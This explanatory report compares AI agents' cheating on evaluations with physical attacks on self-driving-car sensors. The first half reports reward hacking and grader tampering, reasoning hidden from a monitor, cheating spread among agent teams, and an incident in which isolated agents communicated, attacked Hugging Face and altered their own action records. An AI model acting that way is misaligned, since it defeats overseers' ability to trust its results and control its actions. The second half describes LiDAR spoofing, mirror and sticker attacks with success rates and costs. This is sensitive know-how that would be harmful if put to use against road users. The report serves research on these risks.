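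The AI-security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
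|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst rate is nearly 80 times the best. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the difference must come from the models themselves, probably in large part from their training. The ranking of models with similar rates is less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

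These rates cover more than tampering with the scorer. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is closer to gaming than tampering, because the agent met the literal request and left the scorer alone. An agent with a rate of 4.1% may therefore tamper with its scorer much less often than that.

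The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, and warns that its automated monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the evaluation, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems that were not their target, and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. Looking up an answer is gaming because it leaves the grader intact, while attacking the machine that runs the evaluation could be a step towards tampering.

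Reported cheating rates depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. The 37.1% figure is a share of passes, while the 0.3% figure is a share of all logs. NIST also cautions that its counts reflect what its review tool detected in old data from various models.

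Reports from people using agents in their own work are one of the few sources that list tampering separately. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 217 complaints (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. These are shares of complaints, so they can't be turned into rates per task. They suggest that users notice test tampering much less often than other kinds of cheating, though an agent that edits a test may be harder to catch.

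### Difficulty, access and penalties

The most direct evidence about cost comes from experiments that change only the difficulty of a task, the ease of reaching the grader or the penalty for cheating. Few such experiments exist, and most of them count gaming and tampering together.

Difficulty seems to affect gaming most when a task is impossible. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios, which varied the difficulty, the threats in the prompt and whether the prompt forbade hacking. When the task was impossible, agents often hacked the evaluation even though the prompt prohibited it, and many acknowledged that they were being dishonest. One of AISI's cases also began with a task that was impossible, because of a configuration error. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside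 the institute's systems and set off a security alert, though nobody reported any damage.

The detour inequality helps to explain this, since tampering can be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds *r*/*r′*. On an impossible task the honest reward, *r*, is zero, so any chance of success is enough. If the grader gave half marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, tampering would have to succeed more than half the time to be worthwhile. The inequality describes what training may encourage, and a frozen policy may keep that behaviour after release.

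Atinafu and Cohen provide the clearest measurement of the effect of ease of access, though they measured only tampering, not gaming. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks and counted any edit to the code that computes or reports the score as an attempt to tamper. The agents tried to tamper in half of their runs without being told to cheat. All of these attempts compromised the score when the agents could edit the evaluation code, but none did when the researchers computed the score from a clean copy outside the workspace.

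That protection increased the median running time by about 25–31%. With a control agent that made no edits, the full set of defences added only about 2%, because there were fewer repeated evaluations to check. Even with the lock, a scripted attacker could still train on the test data unless the researchers also blocked access to those files.

The rate of one half may be a product of the experiment's design. Atinafu and Cohen used two versions of the agent, each for half of the runs, and got the same rate with both of the small open language models they tested. One version may have edited the evaluation code every time and the other never. The experiment is better evidence about the lock than about how often a more capable agent would tamper.

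Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis compared ordinary instructions with a request to solve the challenges legitimately, and with a longer prompt that listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the longer prompt. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under the longer prompt, though some of those increases may be due to chance, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt and one extra case moves its rate by more than four percentage points.

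Unlike a threat in a prompt, a penalty in training changes the policy. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions. The REALab agents that learned to move their blocks a little at a time had responded similarly to a tampering detector. A penalty for detected tampering can thus teach an agent to avoid detection, which lowers the measured rate of tampering but makes tampering harder to detect.

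### When other agents accept the cheat

Vaid ran 17 experiments on cheating among agents that can see one another's work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. They had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating mostly meant writing code to fit the faulty test, which is gaming, but Vaid also counted edits to the test file as cheating.

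Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which a program marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. The table gives some results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
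|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
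| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The line about the audit is one of the few tests of a penalty, but it combines the penalty with the reversal, so either could have caused the drop. Even with that line, two-thirds of the agents copied a cheat that had apparently got another agent penalized.

A teammate's cheat makes cheating easier for an agent in two ways. It supplies working code, which saves the agent the effort of finding a method, and a label marking it as accepted indicates that the method is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents identical code with different labels. Agents copied the code far more often when it was labeled as accepted than when it was labeled as rejected, its acceptance had been reversed, or it had no label, so the label itself had an effect. But many agents copied rejected cheats, so access to a method probably matters too.

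The evidence that acceptance affects cheating is strong, but "social" may not be quite the right word for it, because the acceptance can come from an automatic grader as well as from a group. The sentence in the second row, which described how the system decided what to accept, raised cheating to 44% among agents with no teammates. Some may have taken it as permission from whoever set the task. In another experiment, lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases when they saw a working cheat with no named source, compared with 4 of 60 when they didn't. Attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

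The effect also depends on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases after seeing the same accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. The difference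 nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes cheating that arose spontaneously in a group of 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 open mathematical problems. The cheating began when the agents reached harder conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and others learned of it through a shared library of successful submissions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the paper's account of agents that were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the tool for reporting problems. This was gaming because the agents exploited the flaw without altering the system, and all but the first agent needed almost no effort to discover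 it.

### The evaluation incident of July 2026

Several of these conditions occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit flaws in software. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

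The agents were mainly looking for information about how the benchmark would score them. Many had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and the instructions said that any other approach would fail. According to OpenAI's own report, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models judged some tasks impossible, which appears to have motivated the cheating, and they spent much more time discussing the hardest ones.

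Within hours, and with relatively little effort, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, which would have been gaming. But they wrongly believed that the grader would also read the records of their actions and reject such answers, so they spent days looking for ways to tamper by falsifying those records, replacing the software they were supposed to attack or interfering with the grading. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests.

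The agents wrongly believed there was a check that made cheating much harder, and they responded by trying more ambitious methods. A better detector deters an agent only if the agent can gain something from honest work, and agents with impossible tasks could gain nothing from it. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They had little to lose, and together they achieved results that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have.

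About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident doesn't show how often released models would do the same. It does weaken the objection that tampering appears only in experiments designed to produce it, because OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill and assigned the impossible tasks by accident.

Despite this effort, the attack yielded little that would have helped the agents deceive the grader. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. Because there was so much material, Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time.

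## Laboratory and road experiments on vehicle sensors

Someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car usually has to work from outside, through its sensors or surroundings, whereas some coding agents can edit their own tests. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on such attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. The survey traces how each false reading could pass through a vehicle's software and change its movement, and identifies where this could fail.

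### What the sensors measure

A camera records only the brightness and colour of the light from each direction, so software has to work out what the objects are and how far away they are. A sticker on a sign, an image projected onto the road or a bright light shining into the lens can mislead that software. Attackers usually design a sticker in advance, but the car's view of it changes with distance, angle and lighting, so it's hard to make one that works reliably against a moving car.

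LiDAR fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and each pulse makes a round trip, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object about 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of thousands of dots. A simple LiDAR can't distinguish its own echoes from similar pulses sent by someone else, so an attacker's pulses can add false points or replace true ones.

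Radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching. Cars use it for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. A transmitter that imitates the radar's signal can create a false object or make a real one appear in the wrong place, and a strong enough signal can hide real objects. Radio signals weaken with distance, which limits how far away the attacker can be.

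A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so forged signals from a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Aircraft and ships also report this kind of interference in ordinary service. The attacker can usually control the false position only to within a few metres, and a self-driving car also estimates its position in other ways.

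Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation with microscopic moving parts on a chip. Software adds up these measurements to estimate speed and position, so a small error grows quickly. A constant false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by 5 metres after 10 seconds (½ × 0.1 × 10²). Sound at certain pitches can shake the moving parts, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the sensor's signals. Both methods require a source that is close to the sensor and carefully aligned with it. Drones are particularly vulnerable because they rely on inertial sensors to stay stable.

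### From a false reading to a false manoeuvre

A false reading matters only if it changes what the car does. In the usual design, perception software finds objects in the sensor data, fusion software combines the results from different sensors, and tracking software matches each object with the same object in earlier frames. A frame is one complete picture or scan, often a tenth of a second long. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go next, and planning software decides whether to brake or steer.

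Zhang, Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a ghost vehicle. Suppose an attacker fires laser pulses at a car's LiDAR so that it reports another vehicle ahead on an empty road. The car will brake hard only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The detection software classifies the false points as a vehicle.
2. The fusion software keeps the ghost, even though the camera shows an empty road.
3. The ghost lasts for enough frames that the tracking software doesn't discard it as noise.
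4. The ghost appears close enough to the car, and in its path, to require an immediate response.

The fourth condition conflicts with the first, because a nearby vehicle is much harder to fake than a distant one. The number of LiDAR points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, since both its width and its height appear smaller from farther away. A car that returns 200 points at 40 metres would return about 3,200 at 10 metres. A sparse, slightly misshapen cluster of points can therefore pass for a distant car, but a convincing nearby car needs thousands of correctly placed points.

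Those points must also cover a wider angle. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 2 degrees at 50 metres and about 20 degrees at 5 metres. The equipment in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) could place false points across only 8 degrees, enough to span a car about 13 metres away. Later equipment covers a much wider angle, but newer LiDARs make it harder to place the points accurately. The survey concludes that faking objects within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

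Fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is the least-tested of the four conditions. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (working out where the vehicle is), only 4 were tested on systems that use it. The other 55 results describe what happens to a car that relies on the attacked sensor. They may still apply to a car whose software gives more weight to LiDAR than to its cameras, but that would need testing.

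Keeping up the deception for long enough is also harder than the success rate per frame suggests. If an attack works in 90% of frames and its failures are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of working in ten frames in a row, or roughly one second (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This is only a rough guide because real failures tend to come in clusters. Tracking software also makes brief deceptions less useful, since it discards a false object that appears for a single frame and keeps track of a real object that disappears for one.

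Many experiments also use simpler software than a real car would. In one, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that a vehicle's prediction software expected the car to move, which made the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The same attack would probably fail against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, because it smooths the paths of objects and doesn't predict movement for stationary cars. Other attacks assume knowledge that an outsider is unlikely to have. For example, an attacker who uses false satellite signals to distort a car's LiDAR data must know what the LiDAR is recording.

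The survey's assessments are expert judgements, not measurements. Fifteen specialists checked a sample of them, each reviewing a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the analysis correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% were satisfied with its treatment of uncertainty. The survey is therefore a good guide to where an attack might fail, but not to how likely it is to fail.

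### LiDAR experiments on older and newer sensors

The first LiDAR spoofing experiment, in 2015, sent a sensor's own pulses back to it after a delay. This could create false obstacles only directly behind the attacker's device, as seen from the sensor, so the device itself was a nearer obstacle. Researchers removed this restriction in 2017 by synchronising their laser with the sensor, but could inject only about 10 false points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues needed only a few dozen points to create a false obstacle because they exploited weaknesses in Apollo's object detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reported injecting 200 points and no longer assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works. These early studies showed effects on driving only in a simulator.

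All the synchronised attacks in these years targeted Velodyne's VLP-16 sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs, including newer ones. Their improved equipment could inject more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern, enough to draw a recognisable person or car, but only on the VLP-16.

Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the time between pulses, originally to prevent interference between sensors on neighbouring cars. An attacker who wants to draw a false shape must predict when the next pulse will leave, and an error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres. On five sensors with this feature, the typical error ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres. Even an error of 1.5 metres, nearly the width of a car, badly distorts the shape.

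A distorted shape can still fool some detectors. The researchers measured the errors on real sensors, then added simulated false points with the same errors to recorded traffic scenes. The table gives results for one detector, PointPillars, trained on five collections of driving data.

| Training data | Ghost detected, predictable timing | Ghost detected, random timing (average of five sensors) |
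|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo's public dataset | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The same sensor feature blocked most ghosts in one version of the detector and none in another. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a real car from as few as 10 points. This helps when something partly blocks the view, but it also makes almost any cluster of false points look like a car. Hiding a real object from these versions was harder. Making a detector less likely to miss cars may therefore make ghosts easier to create.

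Hiding an object takes less precision than making a fake one appear, because the attacker doesn't have to predict the sensor's timing. Flooding the sensor with pulses scatters the true points at random. The literature usually calls this spoofing, although it is closer to jamming. In one outdoor test, the method hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then simulated the effect on a car controlled by Apollo's software and driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. With three of the sensors, the moving car crashed in all ten runs if the obstacle disappeared when it was 20 metres away, less than two seconds before impact. If the obstacle disappeared at 10 metres, the car crashed in at most one run in ten, presumably because it had already begun to brake.

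The fourth sensor in that simulation, Hesai's XT32, marks its pulses with a pattern, or fingerprint, so it can recognise its own echoes. Interference still hid the obstacle from the detector up to 32% of the time, but the car never crashed. The researchers think the tracking software filled in the gaps. The attack would have looked partly successful if they had measured only the detector.

Manufacturers can't easily make the fingerprint much more complicated, because eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting each measurement into *N* pulses reduces the sensor's range by a factor of about √*N*, so going from one pulse to four would halve the range.

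### Tests at driving speed

Before 2025, the fastest target in a physical LiDAR spoofing experiment had moved at about 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that could track a sensor on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the researchers recorded whether detection software found the pedestrian in the LiDAR data.

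At 60 km/h, with a newer LiDAR that randomises its timing, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away. That is about the braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres. The car takes only 3 seconds to go from 70 to 20 metres away, so the attack doesn't have to last long.

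The researchers also developed a method against sensors with fingerprints. In stationary tests, it removed at least 96% of the points in the target area on two of these sensors, including the XT32. In road tests at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres. Its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres, where it made no measurable difference because the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack.

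To test whether a car would act on the false data, the team used a small research vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into it at 5 km/h. In a second test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. It detected obstacles with an older LiDAR that had predictable timing, so neither result shows what a car with a newer sensor and cameras would do.

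The ghost wall results also support the survey's point about nearby objects. In a separate run at 60 km/h, the attack produced an average of 1,016 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, but 410 within 10 metres. A real wall would have returned more points as the car approached. But at that speed, a ghost 20 metres ahead is close enough to force hard braking, so an attacker who only wants the car to brake may not need a convincing object at 5 metres.

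The experiments never combined high speed with automated driving because the testing site was unsuitable. The researchers saw no major technical obstacle to attacking an automated car at high speed. This is a reasonable inference from the two halves of their work, but the barriers described in the survey still apply, and a car that also uses cameras or radar might still detect the pedestrian.

Interference that hides objects leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect to be easy to detect. A car that detected it could slow down, so the attack would cause a delay instead of a collision. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a jammed point cloud is close to random noise and has no structure left to rebuild the scene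 from, so it tries to use the sensor's more detailed record of the returning light instead.

### Falsifying a vehicle's position

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. The software compares each new point cloud with a map or with the previous scan and finds the position that gives the best match. The matching can tolerate some missing or false points, as it must when a passing lorry blocks part of the view. Early attacks with random false points had little effect on the estimated position along or across the road.

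Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places along a route where the match depends on only a few features. In real-world tests on a ground vehicle with LiDAR, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three localization programs they tested. A car touches the lane line after drifting about 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, so the error was roughly 14 times what an attacker would need on a local road and 6 times what they would need on a motorway.

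The attacker in this study knows the vehicle's route and its type of LiDAR, but not which localization program it runs. These assumptions fit a self-driving bus on a fixed route fairly well. The study also assumes that the vehicle finds its position from LiDAR alone, without satellite navigation or inertial sensors, so the result is less relevant to self-driving cars that combine several sources.

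*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) relaxes two of these limits. Its attack works in city streets and indoors, where walls and corners had previously kept the match stable. It also works on programs that combine LiDAR with inertial measurements. In one street test, it disrupted such a program's position estimate, while two older attacks had no effect.

The same team found that inertial sensors could reveal the attack if their readings were kept separate from the shared estimate, which the false points had corrupted. The researchers' check compares the movement implied by the LiDAR with that measured by the inertial sensors, and switches to the inertial estimate when the two disagree too much. It detected the false positions with over 90% accuracy. The switch can only be temporary, because inertial errors keep growing.

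### Mirrors, signs and road surfaces

All these LiDAR attacks send false signals to the sensor. An attacker can instead change what is on the road and let the sensor measure it.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors and no electronics. A LiDAR calculates an object's position as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. If a pulse goes 10 metres to a mirror, bounces 4 metres to a wall and returns the same way, the LiDAR records an object 14 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where the road may be empty. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real obstacle so that no echo returns from it.

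In outdoor tests, the mirrors created phantom obstacles and hid a traffic cone. False objects triggered emergency braking in an experimental vehicle controlled by Autoware. The mirrors cost about $60, and the attacker needed no access to the vehicle's software, only a general understanding of LiDAR and the vehicle's route.

A mirror attack falls between the physical and sensor channels. The attacker changes only the surroundings, and the sensor times its own pulse correctly but reports an object in the wrong place. Random timing and pulse fingerprints give no protection because the light comes from the sensor itself. The LiDAR in these tests came from the same product series as one of the newer sensors that randomise their timing. Features that make injected signals much harder to use can therefore fail to hinder a $60 mirror attack.

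Zhang, Luo and colleagues also cover alterations that target cameras. Stickers have made research systems misread traffic signs, and patches on the road surface have misled lane-detection software so that a vehicle would steer off the road. The lane error affects steering directly, while a misread sign matters only in some situations. For example, a car may still stop if its map includes the stop sign. Most experiments use stop signs, and researchers know much less about the effects of misreading other signs.

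Fusion gives less protection against altered objects than against false signals. A laser aimed at the LiDAR leaves the camera's picture unchanged, so their readings conflict. A physical object affects every sensor that measures it, and researchers have designed 3D shapes that both cameras and LiDAR fail to detect. Such shapes have to work from many angles and distances, and real conditions rarely match their designers' assumptions. For instance, an attack that hid objects from LiDAR at distances down to 5 metres became less effective as the object got closer.

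A mirror or a road patch, like the stickers in the price comparison by Xu and colleagues, keeps working after the attacker has left and affects one passing vehicle after another. But the attacker gives up control, because the object stays the same for every car and other people can remove it.

### Published costs and what they bought

The table compares the main experiments. A dash means that no total equipment cost is available.

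| Study | Equipment cost | What the attacker knows | Distance | Platform | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | — | How the sensor scans, but not how the detector works | Up to 5 m | One older LiDAR | Detector's output; driving only in a simulator |
| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023 | — | How the sensor scans, for ghosts; almost nothing, for hiding objects | Up to 10 m | Nine LiDARs | Detector's output; crashes only in a simulator |
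| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, high-speed tests | $2,300, plus $11,400 for instruments and a laptop | Where the sensor is mounted; sometimes roughly how it scans | Up to 110 m | Car with a human driver, up to 60 km/h | Detector's output |
| The same study, automated driving | The same | The same; for the ghost wall, exactly how the sensor scans | Roadside | Research vehicle, 5 and 15 km/h | Vehicle hit a mock car and stopped for a ghost wall |
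| *SLAMSpoof*, 2025 | — | Route and type of LiDAR | Roadside | Ground vehicle, LiDAR only | Position estimate |
| *D-SLAMSpoof*, 2026 | — | Route and type of LiDAR | Roadside | Vehicle with LiDAR and inertial sensors | Position estimate |
| Yahia and colleagues, 2025 | About $60 | Road layout and LiDAR in general | Mirrors beside or on the road | Research vehicle | Vehicle braked for a false object |

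Only two of these studies changed the behaviour of a real vehicle, and both used research vehicles. The two published costs differ by a factor of nearly 40, or more than 200 if the laser system's instruments are included. The laser system's researchers bought flexible laboratory instruments so that they could try many variations, and they say much cheaper ones would work with some extra engineering. Copying the system would therefore probably cost closer to $2,300 than to $13,700.

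The more expensive laser system offered greater range and control. It could target a particular car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away, which a fixed mirror can't do. For an attacker who only wants to make some passing vehicle brake, the mirror was cheaper and required less knowledge. Its low price doesn't help an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from one chosen car at speed, because the mirror can't do that.

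These figures also can't be used to calculate the cost of deceiving a commercial robotaxi. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues couldn't test the LiDARs in Waymo's vehicles because Waymo doesn't sell them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues warned companies that use LiDAR before publishing their results, and they acknowledge that private fleets may have their own countermeasures.

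## Evidence from commercial vehicles, aircraft and ships

Most of the road experiments used research vehicles or left the driving to a person. Commercial products are harder to study because their makers keep the software secret, but researchers have tested altered traffic signs on cars sold to the public. Aircraft and ships broadcast their positions, which leaves a record of interference with satellite navigation.

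### Altered traffic signs on four commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera to read traffic signs and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers from earlier research could hide signs from these systems. They borrowed or rented four recent cars made by best-selling brands in the US. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, don't reveal which one they didn't test.

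One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published methods (RP2, SIB and FTE) and designed each method's stickers on two publicly available sign detectors, which gave 30 combinations of function, method and detector. The attacker in this test knows nothing about the car's software, so the attack works only if a sticker that fools a public detector also fools the car.

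The team drove towards each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign it supported. With stickers, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested the stickers on other research detectors.

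Those earlier figures were also poor predictors of which method would work. RP2 and SIB each succeeded once, although their stickers had fooled unfamiliar detectors only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time in the original papers. FTE had fooled them 89.8% of the time and had reportedly worked against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here.

Three failed runs are too few to judge any single combination, since a sticker that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The low overall rate is more reliable because it is based on 84 failed runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" seems too strong, because the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumes that a single model represents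 its whole brand.

An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. No car drove itself through a junction, and an attentive driver could still have obeyed the sign.

### How memory protects a sign

The researchers showed each of the four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

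To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs only one good look. A fake sign has to fool the car just once. Suppose the car gets *m* separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack works at each chance with probability *x*. If the chances are independent, then

probability of hiding a real sign = *xᵐ*

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*.

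For an attack that works half the time at each chance, this gives:

| Chances to recognise the sign | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

Earlier studies mostly scored an attack by the average share of camera frames in which it worked, which can be misleading for a car that remembers signs it has already detected. In the team's outdoor measurements, FTE hid a stop sign in 89% of frames from less than 5 metres away but in only 3% of frames from 15 to 20 metres. Its average over the full 30 metres was 47.5%, although a car with such memory would almost certainly have detected the sign between 15 and 20 metres away.

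Wang and colleagues therefore rescored the three hiding methods, assuming that the car travels at 25 to 35 mph and needs up to one second to store a sign in memory.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, attacker knows the detector | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, attacker knows the detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, attacker knows the detector | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, detector unknown | 39.1% | 12.6% |

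SIB can also create fake signs. It looked better at hiding signs than at faking them under the old scoring, but accounting for memory reverses that order. The rescored success rates are 87.6% for faking and 45.1% for hiding when the attacker knows the detector, and 64.2% and 12.4% when the attacker doesn't. These rates were calculated using research detectors, since the team tested only hiding on the four cars.

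Memory can't fully explain why the stickers did so badly on commercial cars. No sticker worked on the one car without it, and both successes were against a car that had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones used to design the stickers.

The slow test speed may also have made hiding the sign look harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a sticker had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole approach about 9% of the time at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. These figures are rough because they assume that the chance in each second is independent of the others, which is not really true.

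### Counting interference with aircraft

Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented attack on sensors outside the laboratory, but published counts measure different things, and some combine jamming with spoofing.

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* credited ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, with a count of 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. ICAO's *RASG-MID Annual Safety Report 2020-2024* includes that number but credits IATA, the airlines' trade association. Faqir (2025) had presented it to a regional safety meeting on IATA's behalf in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*. The count comes from incident reports that airlines share with one another, so it includes only events that crews noticed and reported.

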